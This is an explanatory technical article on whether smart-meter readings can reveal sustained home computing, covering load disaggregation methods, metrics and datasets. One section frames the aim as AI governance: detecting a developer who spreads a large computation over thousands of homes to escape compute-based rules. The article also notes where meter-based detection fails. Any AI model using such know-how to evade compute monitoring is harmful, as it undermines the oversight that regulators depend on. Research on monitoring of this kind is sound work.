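# Detecting sustained computing in homes from smart-meter data

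## What a smart meter records and why anyone would look for computing in it

A smart meter records how much electricity a household uses in each short interval, usually 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and sends the readings to the network company or supplier. The meters it replaces keep a running total that somebody has to visit the house to read. Utilities paid for the change mainly to make billing automatic and accurate. But the readings also show how a household's use rises and falls during the day, and since the 1980s researchers have tried to estimate how much individual appliances used from the household total alone. They call this load disaggregation, or non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM).

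Analysis of smart-meter data usually detects appliances such as kettles and washing machines by their switching on and off. A computer that runs near full power for many hours or days instead raises every reading by about the same amount, night and day. Electricity companies want to find such loads because some of them belong to cryptocurrency miners. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have other reasons to look for them.

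### Power, energy and the reading interval

Power is the rate at which a device draws electricity, measured in watts or kilowatts (kW). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and it appears on the bill.

Suppose the fridge, the router and a few devices on standby in one home together draw 0.15 kW, and a computer in the spare room draws 0.5 kW around the clock. Somebody boils a 3 kW kettle for three minutes. Over that half-hour the home uses:

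- 0.15 kW × 0.5 h = 0.075 kWh for the fridge, router and standby devices
- 0.5 kW × 0.5 h = 0.25 kWh for the computer
- 3 kW × 0.05 h = 0.15 kWh for the kettle

The meter records only the sum, 0.475 kWh. Dividing by half an hour gives an average power of 0.95 kW, although the home drew 3.65 kW while the kettle was on. In the next half-hour, with no kettle, the sum is 0.325 kWh and the average is 0.65 kW.

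The reading interval is the time each recorded value covers, here half an hour. Companies may present the same reading as average power in kW or as energy in kWh. ESB Networks, which runs Ireland's electricity distribution network, explains on its help page *Your energy consumption* that its data file gives the average power over the preceding 30 minutes, while suppliers show energy. A value of 0.25 kW in the file therefore appears as 0.125 kWh on the supplier's screen. Suppliers may also add the half-hourly values into hourly figures.

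Averaging reduces the kettle's peak but not the computer's steady load. The kettle's 3 kW becomes 0.3 kW in a half-hourly reading and 0.15 kW in an hourly one, while the computer's 0.5 kW stays at 0.5 kW whatever the interval. Over a day the computer uses 12 kWh, as much as 80 boils of the kettle. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual complaint about half-hourly data, in this case from Irish meters, that a kettle, shower pump or cooker hob can start and finish inside a single interval. That problem doesn't affect a machine that runs for a week, which is hard to detect because it produces no event to look for except when it starts and stops.

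### Active and reactive power

A meter could record reactive power as well as active power, which is measured in watts. Mains voltage completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. In a plain heater, the current rises and falls in step with the voltage, and all the energy becomes heat. In a motor, the current lags behind the voltage, so for part of each cycle energy flows back towards the grid. Active power is the net flow, which does the work and which households pay for. Reactive power is the part that flows back and forth without doing any work. Engineers measure it in volt-amperes reactive (var).

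For a current that follows a smooth wave, with voltage V, current I and a lag of φ between them:

- active power = V × I × cos φ
- reactive power = V × I × sin φ

The power factor is active power divided by V × I. A 500-watt heater on a 230-volt supply draws about 2.2 amperes and has a power factor of 1. A motor that uses 500 watts with a power factor of 0.8 costs the household the same to run, but it draws about 2.7 amperes and has a reactive power of 375 var.

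Some electronic devices draw current in bursts near the peak of the voltage wave. This current contains harmonics, which are components at multiples of the mains frequency, and they lower the power factor. Two loads with the same wattage can therefore differ in reactive power and harmonics. These differences would help tell a computer from a heater, but analysts rarely have either measurement.

### What reaches the utility and what stays in the home

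NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators, lists power, energy, voltage, current and reactive power among the quantities that current American meters can collect and store. However, Ashok, Reno and colleagues reported in *Systematic Study of Data Requirements and AMI Capabilities for Smart Meter Analytics* (2019) that most smart meters recorded voltage and active power, that reactive power was often missing, and that many utilities had not enabled harmonics or power factor because of cost or other concerns. Some utilities may have enabled more of these measurements in the seven years since, but it is still worth checking that a utility has reactive power data before planning an analysis around it.

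Utilities may also round the values they keep. A resolution of 0.1 kW was enough for Ashok and colleagues to work out which homes share a transformer and how the cables run. Rounding to 0.1 kW can change each reading by up to 0.05 kW. That hardly matters for a house full of mining machines, but it is a tenth of what the spare-room computer draws.

In Ireland, each smart meter records daily totals of electricity taken from and sent to the grid, according to ESB Networks' *Smart meters and data*. It also records those totals broken down into periods of up to 30 minutes, events such as faults, and measurements of power quality that help engineers diagnose problems like low voltage. The meter contacts ESB Networks about every two hours. The supplier, a separate business, receives only the minimum it needs to bill the customer's chosen tariff. *Smart Meters*, a page from the Irish energy regulator,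 CRU, says that a supplier reads the more detailed data only if the customer has asked for a smart service and given permission.

ESB Networks keeps the 30-minute data for seven years if the customer is on a tariff that uses it, and for two years otherwise. Retention matters more for constant loads than for most appliances, because a constant load can be recognized as new only by comparing it with data from the months before it began.

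British meters also supply half-hourly readings, but householders can get much more frequent ones by pairing the meter with an add-on called a consumer access device. *BMI* (Fergus and Chalmers, 2020), a chapter on detecting fuel poverty from meter readings, describes how this device provides whole-home readings every 10 seconds. This gives 8,640 readings a day, compared with 48 in the half-hourly record. The 10-second readings are not routinely sent to the supplier and stay in the home unless the device passes them to an app or service. Irish customers can similarly get near-real-time readings through an in-home display or a device linked to a phone, according to CRU's *Smart Meter Upgrade*.

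Many American meters have an equivalent feature, a short-range radio that broadcasts to devices in the house. *Deactivated*, by Mission:data, which campaigns for customers' access to their own data, accuses utilities of turning off the data-sharing features of 14 million meters. Without the radio, customers get only 5-, 15-, 30- or 60-minute readings that arrive 4 to 24 hours late.

American smart meters record at different intervals. *AMI Data Quality and Collection Method Considerations* (Blakely, Reno and Ashok) reproduces a 2016 breakdown of 70 federally supported projects with 16.3 million meters, about 14.5 million of them in homes. Most of the residential meters recorded hourly, and 15 minutes was the next most common interval. The same paper notes that utilities often reduce 15-minute data to hourly values afterwards. Cost is much of the reason for these long intervals. *Review of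 Smart Meter Data Analytics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) attributes the scarcity of second-by-second data to the expense of sending and storing it. The hourly share has probably fallen since 2016. Many rural co-operatives have replaced their first smart meters, or plan to, with models that record at shorter intervals, according to their trade association's *Electric Cooperatives Continue to Lead Industry AMI Deployment* (NRECA, 2026).

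### How many homes have one

In Great Britain, 75% of homes had a smart electricity meter at the end of June 2026 (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026, *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026*). In 3.8% of homes the meter was in "traditional mode", meaning that it did not communicate with the supplier, which left 71% of homes with a meter that suppliers could read remotely.

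ESB Networks has installed more than two million smart meters in Irish homes, farms and businesses. More than four in five households have one, the same share Nanjundamurthy and colleagues give for late 2025.

The latest official American figures are for December 2023. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering*, an annual report by staff of the federal energy regulator, counts 128.4 million advanced meters, including 77.3% of residential meters. To qualify, a meter only has to record at least hourly and deliver its data at least daily. NRECA has since calculated from 2024 federal data that 87% of co-operatives' meters qualify, and 83% in the rest of the industry. That would be a rise of at least six percentage points in a year, after 4.5 points the year before, so the two counts may not use quite the same base.

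The share of residential meters that were advanced varied widely by region, from 25.4% in New England to 90.5% in the states from Texas to Arkansas and Louisiana. Any search of interval data would thus have missed about three-quarters of New England's homes, and it would miss more than a quarter of British homes today. In some places residents can also refuse a smart meter. FERC describes a May 2025 Colorado law that requires utilities to tell residential customers about their right to do so. Someone could use that right to hide a load, although most people who refuse a meter presumably have other reasons.

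### Who wants to find computing in homes

Electricity companies have the most immediate reason to look for computing in homes. A miner is a computer, often purpose-built, that runs continuously to earn cryptocurrency. Several miners in one house can draw more power than the wiring or local transformer can safely carry, and some operators bypass the meter or run what amounts to a business on a household tariff. Utilities have searched their own records for such customers. Some also have a duty to tackle electricity theft, such as ESB Networks, whose licence has a condition on detecting and preventing it.

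The reason for looking for AI computing is less direct. Some AI rules depend on how much computing went into a system, and they are only as effective as the means of detecting that computing. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a building, cooling and a grid connection of many megawatts. This raises the question of whether a developer could escape notice by spreading a large computation over many private machines.

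Ten megawatts of computing, divided into loads of 1 kW, would occupy 10,000 homes, and each home would use an extra 24 kWh a day. The developer would have replaced one conspicuous load with 10,000 modest ones, most of them probably behind a smart meter. The computation might not run well in that form, because home internet connections carry far less data than the cables between machines in a data centre, but that is a separate engineering problem. The question for meter readings is whether anyone could use them to notice the 10,000 loads. The utilities' hunt for miners is the nearest thing to a field trial of this, since a utility can send someone to the house to check whether its suspicion was right.

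### Three separate questions

A claim that a smart meter can "detect computing" may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

1. Was there a new constant load? Ordinary interval readings and a record of earlier months may be enough. The spare-room computer adds 0.25 kWh to every half-hour, including those in the middle of the night when little else is running.
2. Was the load a computer? A heater or a pump left running can add the same number of watts. Separating them takes something more, such as reactive power, faster readings or knowledge of what the household owns.
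3. What was it computing? A meter measures electricity and has no access to the data inside the machine. Two programs that keep the same computer equally busy can leave the same readings behind.

A new constant load may not be a computer, and a computer may not belong to a miner or an AI developer. Press reports and sales material often treat these three findings as the same, so it helps to check which one a reported success concerns.

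A test that flags homes will also make mistakes. Take 10,000 homes, of which 100 have the load in question, and a test with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with the load | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Homes without it | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All homes | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of homes with the load that the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of homes without the load that the test flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged homes that have the load, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the flagged homes therefore don't have the load, even though the test has high sensitivity and a low false-alarm rate.

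## How appliance use is separated from a single household total

To measure how much electricity refrigerators or water heaters used in homes, American utilities in the early 1980s had to put a sensor on each appliance and run wires through the house. George Hart, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out how to get much of the same information from one instrument at the meter socket. Later researchers replaced most of his software, first with probability models and then with neural networks.

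### Hart's method

A household total contains little information about which appliances are on. A home drawing 620 W might be running a fridge and a computer, or a television and several lamps. A sudden rise of 120 W narrows the possibilities much more, because probably only one or two appliances in that home produce a step of that size. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method* (Hart, 1984), a progress report to the American utilities' research institute, therefore uses changes in power and ignores the level of power.

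Hart, Kern and Schweppe, in *Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus*, their patent on the method, set out the full sequence:

1. Find the steps. The instrument measures the home's active and reactive power about once a second. The software waits until both hold still, which the patent defines as staying within 35 W and 35 var for two seconds. When the power moves and settles again, the software records the difference between the two steady levels. This skips the brief surge when a motor starts.
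2. Group similar steps. Each step becomes a point on a chart, with active power on one axis and reactive power on the other. Steps from the same appliance fall close together and form a cluster. An isolated point may come from a rarely used appliance, from measurement noise or from two appliances switching at once.
3. Pair rises with falls. The software matches each rise with a later fall of about the same size. The power of the step multiplied by the time between them gives the energy used.
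4. Name the clusters. A lookup table lists what to expect of each type of appliance. A refrigerator should add 100 to 500 W on one of the two live wires that supply an American home, and an electric water heater about 4,000 W spread over both. The table can also include the usual length of a cycle and the time of day.

A fridge motor and a set of incandescent bulbs may both add 120 W, but they fall into separate clusters because their reactive power differs.

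The mains voltage also drifts during the day, which can produce false steps. In the patent's example, a heater that draws 1,000 W at 120 volts draws 840 W at 110 volts. If the voltage then rises back to 120, the household total jumps by 160 W, much as it would if a fridge switched on. Hart and his co-inventors corrected for this by dividing each power measurement by the square of the voltage and multiplying by 120 squared.

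When two appliances switch at the same time, the step matches neither. The 1984 program then tried pairs of known appliances to see whether two of their steps added up to the one it had found. It skipped impossible pairs, such as any that required a fridge to turn on when it was already on. Hart thought this would work for a small number of appliances but take a lot of computation for hundreds.

### A fridge, a kettle and a desktop computer

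Take a home where the router and standby devices draw 60 W and 10 var. Over twenty minutes, Hart's instrument might record the following:

| Time | Active power | Reactive power | Step | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 60 W | 10 var | | Router and standby |
| 18:04 | 180 W | 100 var | +120 W, +90 var | Fridge on |
| 18:10 | 3,180 W | 100 var | +3,000 W, 0 var | Kettle on |
| 18:13 | 180 W | 100 var | −3,000 W, 0 var | Kettle off |
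| 18:20 | 62 W | 12 var | −118 W, −88 var | Fridge off |

Pairing the two fridge steps gives 120 W for 16 minutes, or 0.032 kWh. The kettle's pair gives 3,000 W for 3 minutes, or 0.15 kWh. After a few days, the fridge's steps form a tight cluster and the kettle's form another far from it. The 2 W difference between the fridge's rise and fall doesn't matter, because the clustering allows for some variation.

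Now someone turns on a desktop computer, which idles at 80 W, and starts a calculation that lasts ten days. During the calculation, the computer's power draw varies from moment to moment between 430 and 520 W.

The calculation produces one large rise and one large fall in ten days. A fridge that cycles three or four times an hour, which Hart found typical, produces 720 to 960 of each. Since the clustering relies on changes that recur, it would probably treat the computer's two changes as noise. Pairing may also fail, because the rise and fall can differ in size. If the computer jumps from 80 to 500 W at the start and drops from 440 to 80 W at the end, the rise is 420 W and the fall is 360 W. The computer's power also swings throughout the ten days by more than the 35 W that the patent allows. If the swings come every second or so, the software never detects a steady level, and it misses the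 fridge as well as the computer.

Hart knew about this weakness. His 1984 report puts light dimmers, power tools and ham radios in a class of continuously variable appliances that he could not recognize satisfactorily. He could only suggest discarding the periods when their power use was changing, which for the desktop computer would mean discarding all ten days.

Hart's 1989 article *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, written mainly as a warning about privacy, reported tests of a prototype in three homes. The prototype detected 75 to 90% of the on and off events of the appliances it identified. Hart listed three kinds of appliance that the method could not monitor: those with low power, those with continuously variable power and those that nobody ever switches on or off. He did not think this mattered much for utilities' research into appliance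 use, and he was probably right, but a computer that runs for weeks at varying power belongs to the second group and nearly to the third.

By 1992 Hart had extended the method to appliances with several distinct power levels. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, an overview drawn from his 1992 paper, describes these appliances as finite-state machines, each defined by a list of states and the permitted moves between them. A three-way lamp has four states (off, low, medium and high). One frost-free refrigerator needed six, because its compressor, defrosting heater and interior light switch separately. A computer that settled at a few fixed power levels would fit this scheme, but one whose power follows its workload is more like a dimmer, which has no fixed levels.

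All of this assumes about one measurement a second. According to the patent, less frequent measurement leads to more errors. A half-hourly meter records 1,800 times less often.

### One equation with many unknowns

Most later methods start from the same equation:

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + x_N(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the household total at time t, each x is the power of one of the N appliances, and ε(t) is measurement noise. Only y is known. *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (2015) points out that the equation has no unique solution, so a disaggregation method has to use other information, such as the typical power of each appliance, how often it switches, or examples from other homes.

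The simplest approach is combinatorial search. The analyst lists the appliances and the power each usually draws. For each reading, the software tries every combination of appliances being on or off and keeps the one whose sum is closest to the total. Suppose the list is a 120 W fridge, a 500 W computer, a 500 W heater and a 3,000 W kettle, and the total is 620 W. The fridge plus either the computer or the heater adds up to exactly 620 W, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. It also treats every reading separately, so its answer may switch from the computer to the heater and back several times a minute.

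The number of combinations doubles with each appliance. Ten appliances have 1,024 combinations and 20 have 1,048,576.

### Factorial hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model takes earlier readings into account. It describes an appliance as a set of states, such as off and on, each with a typical power. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another between consecutive readings. The states are "hidden" because the meter doesn't record them, and "Markov" means that the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

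A factorial hidden Markov model has one such chain for every appliance in the home. The chains run side by side, and the meter records only the sum of their power. *SDP Relaxation with Randomized Rounding for Energy Disaggregation* (2016) gives a common version, in which appliance i draws a constant power μᵢ(s) whenever it is in state s. The software has to infer which state each appliance was in at each reading. It looks for the sequences of states that make this total as small as possible:

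Σₜ [ (y(t) − Σᵢ μᵢ(sᵢ(t)))² / 2σ² − Σᵢ log Pᵢ(sᵢ(t−1) → sᵢ(t)) ]

The part before the minus sign penalizes mismatch with the meter, where σ is the typical size of the noise. The part after it penalizes improbable switching, where Pᵢ is the transition probability.

Suppose the readings come once a minute and the fridge, when on, has a 1 in 15 chance of turning off in any given minute. The model gives the fridge turning off a penalty of −log(1/15), or about 2.7. The computer turns off once in ten days, or 14,400 minutes, so the penalty for turning it off is about 9.6. If the total falls from 620 to 500 W, the model can explain the drop with a small penalty by having only the fridge turn off. An explanation in which the computer turned off would also need the fridge to turn off and the heater to turn on in the same minute, which carries a much higher penalty. So once the model infers that the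 computer is running, it tends to keep it on in later readings, which is an improvement on combinatorial search.

The model must still assign the 500 W to either the computer or the heater at the start. If the heater has a thermostat and normally cycles, ten unbroken days of heating are very improbable, so the model assigns the load to the computer. If the heater is one that somebody leaves on, the model has almost no basis for choosing between them. The model also assumes constant power within each state, which fits poorly with a computer that varies between 430 and 520 W. The analyst must either give the computer several states or allow for a lot of noise, which makes small appliances harder to find.

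Modeling more states per appliance greatly increases the computation required. A home's joint state is the combination of all its appliances' states, so M appliances with K states each have K to the power of M joint states. Twenty appliances have about a million joint states if each has two states, and about 3.5 billion if each has three. An exact calculation has to consider all of them at every reading, so researchers use approximations. *SDP Relaxation* replaces the yes-or-no choice of states with a continuous problem that a computer can solve efficiently, then rounds the answer back to definite states. *Event-driven Two-stage Solution to Non-intrusive Load Monitoring* (2021) updates the states only when the total changes sharply. This requires much less computation, but it depends on steps in the total, as Hart's method did.

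No list of appliances is complete, so some models add a term U(t) for everything that isn't on it. In the version that *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* describes, the probability of U depends only on how much it changes between readings:

p(U) ∝ exp( −(1/2v²) Σₜ |U(t+1) − U(t)| )

The constant v sets how strongly the model penalizes change. A steady 500 W load therefore adds to this term only when it starts and stops. If the computer is not on the list, the model will tend to place it in U, together with the router and whatever else is always on. An analyst could watch U for a new constant load but could not tell from U what the load was.

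### Neural networks

Hidden Markov models needed a description of each appliance in advance. *Training Nonintrusive Load Monitoring Algorithms Without Supervision From Submeters* (Castangia, Girmay and colleagues, 2024) attributes the models' poor accuracy by modern standards largely to this requirement. Neural networks instead learn from homes where researchers have recorded both the total electricity use and that of individual appliances. Kelly and Knottenbelt first tried this in 2015, and their networks outperformed both combinatorial search and factorial hidden Markov models.

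Their networks took in a window of consecutive readings and returned a window of the appliance's power, an arrangement called sequence-to-sequence. Zhang and colleagues later proposed sequence-to-point learning, which works as follows:

1. Take a window of the household total, for example 99 readings at 8-second intervals, or about 13 minutes.
2. Pass it through layers of learned weights, which produce one number: the target appliance's estimated power at the middle of the window.
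3. During training, compare that number with the sub-meter's reading at the same moment and adjust the weights to reduce the error.
4. Move the window along by one reading and repeat.

Researchers usually train a separate network for each appliance. In *Few Labels are all you need*, Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025) write the household total as the appliance of interest plus a "noise" term for everything else in the home. With 20 appliances, this means training 20 networks instead of modelling a million combinations of appliance states. But the 20 estimates may not add up to the total, and any load without a trained network is missing from the results.

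The early networks were mostly convolutional, sliding small learned filters along the window to find local shapes such as a sharp rise. Recurrent networks, which process the readings in order and carry a memory forward, were also common. Transformers came next and represent each reading using all the others in the window, with learned weights for how much each one counts. This can help with a washing machine, whose heating, washing and spinning may be half an hour apart. BERT4NILM (2020) is a well-known transformer, and NILMFormer (2025) is a newer one.

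The length of the window matters for a computer that runs for days. Peeris, Thennakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, used windows of 21 to 85 minutes, and Castangia and colleagues used windows of up to four and a half hours. The computer would run throughout any of these windows, so they would contain no rise or fall for the network to recognize. The only sign of the computer would be that the home's lowest readings were 500 W higher than without it, and many homes have a high baseload for other reasons.

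### Training with fewer labels

Petralia and colleagues, some of whom work for the French electricity company EDF, put the cost of sub-metering individual appliances in a few dozen homes at several hundred thousand euros. Castangia and colleagues think the expense of sub-meter data is the main reason disaggregation has mostly stayed in the laboratory for more than thirty years. They trained their networks without sub-meters by marking when appliances started and stopped in the total readings of Italian homes.

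CamAL, the method in *Few Labels are all you need*, requires even less. It is weakly supervised, meaning that its training labels record whether an appliance ran at some point during a long window of readings, but not when. Five convolutional networks each estimate the probability that the appliance ran during the window. If the average estimate is above 0.5, CamAL identifies the parts of the window that contributed most to the networks' estimates and marks them as "on", taking the level of the household total into account. It then assigns the appliance its average power during those times, capped at the household total.

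Petralia and colleagues also tried training on ownership alone, using a single yes-or-no label for each home, which a questionnaire can supply. Computer ownership would be of little use as a label because so many homes have a computer, but a utility that has inspected homes for miners has a suitable label for each home it inspected.

CamAL locates an appliance by contrast with the rest of the window, so it would have no contrast to use if a computer ran throughout. Petralia and colleagues deliberately excluded always-on devices, such as fridges. The earlier stage, which only detects whether the window contains the appliance, might still detect such a computer.

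### Measuring how wrong the estimates are

Researchers score disaggregation against sub-meters, mostly with two measures. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference in watts between the estimate x̂(t) and the true power x(t) over T readings:

MAE = (1/T) Σₜ |x̂(t) − x(t)|

A low MAE can be misleading for appliances that are rarely on. A 3 kW kettle that runs for 12 minutes a day averages only 25 W over the day, so a program that always estimates zero has an MAE of 25 W. In tests by Peeris and colleagues, one recurrent network never correctly detected the microwave in an American home. Its MAE was 15.9 W, lower than the 18.5 W of the researchers' own network, which sometimes detected the microwave.

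The F1 score measures whether the program got "on" and "off" right. It combines precision, which in this case is the share of readings marked "on" that really were on, with recall, the share of truly "on" readings that the program marked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a kettle is on for 100 readings and the program marks 80 readings as on, 60 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. A perfect score on each measure is 1. Accuracy, the share of all readings that the program got right, is much less informative. In *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, Ombiro (2026) found two programs that were 99.6% accurate even though they never detected a microwave, because the microwave was nearly always off.

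F1 has the opposite problem for a load that is nearly always on. A program that labeled every reading "on" would score close to 1 in a home with a computer running day and night, but it would also label every reading "on" in a home without one. For constant loads, counting homes is more useful than counting readings, as in the table of 10,000 homes above.

### UK-DALE and REFIT

This research often uses two British datasets, UK-DALE and REFIT. UK-DALE covers five homes, and Castangia and colleagues describe totals recorded every second and appliances every six seconds. REFIT covers 20 homes for about two years, with the total and up to nine appliances in each recorded about every eight seconds. Each home contributed between 4.4 and 7.4 million readings, but the sample of homes is still small.

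The sub-meters aren't always reliable either. Ombiro found that the supposed fridge in one REFIT home was on 0.22% of the time and drew about 1,007 W on average when running, so it was almost certainly something else. Rooftop solar panels affected the recorded totals of two otherwise usable homes, including this one.

Peeris and colleagues tested three modern networks on a UK-DALE home that had played no part in training. They used readings every 10 seconds. The F1 scores were:

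| Appliance | Their small network | NILMFormer | BERT4NILM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Kettle | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Microwave | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Dishwasher | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Washing machine | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Their own network has about 31,000 adjustable weights, compared with 383,000 for NILMFormer and 1.9 million for BERT4NILM, so it is small enough to be a candidate for running inside a meter. NILMFormer had the lowest MAE for the kettle, at 3.0 W, and BERT4NILM had the lowest for the fridge, at 11.2 W. On REDD, a similar American dataset, the best F1 for each appliance ranged from 0.44 for the washing machine to 0.89 for the fridge.

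These figures overstate how well the networks would work on a real household total. Peeris and colleagues replaced the real meter reading with the sum of the target appliances' sub-meters, five in UK-DALE and four in REDD. This sum left out lights, televisions and computers. The scores therefore show how well the networks separate a few known appliances from each other, which is much easier than finding them among all the other loads in a home.

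### Homes the model has not seen

Almost none of the homes in a utility's records have sub-meters, so a program used to search those records needs to be accurate in homes it was not trained on. Many studies have not measured this. A program trained and tested on the same home can learn details specific to that home, such as that the family boils the kettle at seven in the morning or that the fridge draws 90 W.

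Ombiro measured the difference on REFIT, using the real totals. The study tried 270 combinations of conventional machine-learning methods, input features and ways of handling rare events. Ombiro first mixed the readings of all the homes and divided them at random, so that the same homes supplied both training and test data. Then Ombiro repeated the tests with three or four whole homes held back each time. A convolutional network, similar to the sequence-to-point design but trained to answer only "on" or "off", went through the second test as well. The F1 scores were:

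| Appliance | Conventional methods, same homes | Conventional methods, unseen homes | Neural network, unseen homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.556 | 0.474 | 0.497 |
| Washing machine | 0.532 | 0.474 | 0.632 |
| Dishwasher | 0.512 | 0.224 | 0.390 |
| Kettle | 0.570 | 0.421 | 0.533 |
| Microwave | 0.324 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| Weighted average | 0.548 | 0.447 | 0.496 |

The neural network's figures come from a version in which Ombiro tuned the threshold for classifying an appliance as "on", using data from separate homes. With the standard threshold, the network averaged 0.450, hardly better than the conventional methods.

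Performance fell most for the dishwasher when the methods were tested on unseen homes. The conventional methods caught 38% of its "on" readings in familiar homes but only 16% in unseen ones. Results also varied considerably between groups of homes, with the kettle's F1 ranging from 0.23 to 0.59. In a comparison of the best version of each conventional method, the choice of test homes explained about six times as much of the variation as the choice of method.

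In unseen homes, the conventional methods had an F1 of 0.474 for the fridge and the neural network 0.497, which is little or no better than labelling every reading "on". Fridges were on in 31.5% of the readings, so labelling them all "on" would give a precision of 0.315, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.48. This weakness is not apparent from the weighted average, because the fridge supplies 79% of the "on" readings behind it.

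This differs greatly from the 0.95 that Peeris and colleagues reported for a fridge. The datasets and networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the artificial total probably accounts for much of the gap, because a 90 W fridge is much easier to find among four other appliances than among forty.

Other researchers have published much higher scores on REFIT. Ombiro cites a comparison that lists 0.78 to 0.91 for neural networks, but it isn't clear whether those tests used separate homes for training and testing. One of these designs scored 0.63 when its developers tested it on three unseen homes, and 0.83 when another group reran it. The two groups also used different input data and averaging methods, so the choice of homes may explain only part of the difference.

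Petralia and colleagues tested the methods only on homes that were not in the training data. CamAL's F1 averaged 0.38 over 11 combinations of appliance and dataset, compared with 0.16 for the earlier weakly supervised method. It did well on large loads with a distinctive shape, scoring 0.89 for electric showers, 0.74 for electric cars and 0.70 to 0.76 for kettles, but it scored 0.16 or less for microwaves and washing machines. Fully supervised networks needed on average 144 times as many labels to match CamAL, though they did better than it when trained on all the available labels.

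So transfer to new homes is still a problem in 2026, at least for smaller appliances. *Non-Intrusive load monitoring and anomaly detection* (Khazaei, 2025) also lists it among the obstacles to practical use. Another obstacle is the longer interval between readings on ordinary meters. The 2026 Irish study mentioned earlier tries to overcome this with questionnaires.

### How often computers are among the targets

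None of the recent studies described here tried to detect a computer. Their targets were:

- Ombiro: fridge, washing machine, dishwasher, kettle and microwave
- Peeris and colleagues: the same five appliances
- Petralia and colleagues: dishwasher, washing machine, microwave, kettle, electric shower and electric car
- Castangia and colleagues: fridge, washing machine and dishwasher

The three earlier neural-network studies that Ombiro uses for comparison had the same five targets, so none of the seven studies tried to detect computers. This is a small sample of a large field, and other studies may well have tried, but these targets are the field's usual benchmarks. In the 1980s, Hart identified about two dozen appliances in his three test homes, including a water bed and a hot-tub pump, but no computer.

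The researchers had sensible reasons for their choice of appliances. Castangia and colleagues wanted appliances that almost every household owns and could run at another time of day. Petralia and colleagues chose high-power appliances whose use they could locate in time. Ombiro wanted results comparable with earlier work, a goal that tends to keep researchers studying the same five appliances.

The published scores are therefore very weak evidence of how well anyone could detect a computer running hard for days. A kettle's F1 of 0.53 doesn't carry over, because a kettle draws 3 kW briefly, while the computer draws 0.5 kW for a long time. The computer could be easier to detect, because it raises every reading for a week, or harder, because many other things can raise a home's baseload. To find out with these methods, researchers would need sub-meter records of computers under sustained load,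 or at least a reliable list of homes that had a computer running this way.

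## What 15- and 30-minute readings keep and lose

In disaggregation research, "low-frequency" usually means readings every few seconds or minutes, as it still does in Peeris and colleagues' 2026 paper. Most household meters record much less often, so their readings hide most of the appliance switching that disaggregation methods rely on.

### Averaging three loads

An appliance that draws P watts for d minutes of a T-minute interval adds P × d / T watts to the reading. The kettle's three minutes at 3 kW add 300 W to a half-hour reading. If it boils for two minutes before the boundary between two readings and one minute after, it adds 200 W to the first and 100 W to the second.

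Compare the kettle and the 500 W computer with a 1 kW heater whose thermostat turns it on for five minutes and off for five. If all three loads start at the beginning of an interval, they add these amounts:

| Load | 1-minute readings | 15-minute readings | 30-minute readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 3,000 W in three readings | 600 W in one reading | 300 W in one reading |
| Heater | 1,000 W for five readings, then 0 W for five | 667 W and 333 W alternately | 500 W in every reading |
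| Computer | 500 W in every reading | 500 W in every reading | 500 W in every reading |

In one-minute readings, the heater's cycling makes it easy to distinguish from the computer. In half-hour readings the two are identical, because each half-hour contains exactly three of the heater's cycles. A real thermostat is less regular, so its half-hour averages would still vary somewhat, but they preserve little of the cycling that a hidden Markov model relies on to tell a thermostatic heater from a computer.

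Averaging over half an hour does help by mostly cancelling out the rapid swings between 430 and 520 W that made Hart's method fail. The start of the calculation still appears as a rise in power, though it can be spread over two readings. If the computer starts at 10:10, it adds 333 W to the reading for 10:00 to 10:30 and 500 W to the next.

Wang and colleagues describe a study of how well software detects edges, the sudden changes in power when an appliance switches on or off. The detection rate fell sharply once the time between readings exceeded about half the time the appliance was on. By that rule, half-hourly readings suit only appliances that run for an hour or more. A computer running for a week easily meets that condition, but a 500 W rise from one half-hour to the next also happens when someone starts cooking.

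### Large loads survive best

Fergus and Chalmers wrote in 2020 that half-hourly data can show whether anyone is at home but give no reliable information about appliances. Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic for large loads that run for hours.

Vavouris's doctoral thesis, *Complex mixed-methods research design approaches for data mining* (2025), estimated car charging in a German home with a network trained on American homes. Accuracy was 91.84% with 1-minute readings and 87.46% with 15-minute readings. This was only one home, and Vavouris had to mark the true charging periods by hand, but a small loss is consistent with the arithmetic for a load that lasts for hours. Accuracy dropped much more for short loads. For one coffee machine, it fell from 75% with 10-second readings to 59% with 30-second readings, and with 1-minute readings the network could not detect the machine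 in the whole-home total. Vavouris did not try to detect laptops or routers because they use so little energy.

Heating and cooling are intermediate cases, since they use a lot of energy but often cycle in under 30 minutes. *A Modified Sequence-to-point HVAC Load Disaggregation Algorithm* (2022) compared readings at 15, 30 and 60 minutes. In Austin, Texas, which had plenty of labelled training data, longer intervals reduced accuracy only slightly. But the trained network transferred much less well to other areas as the interval grew.

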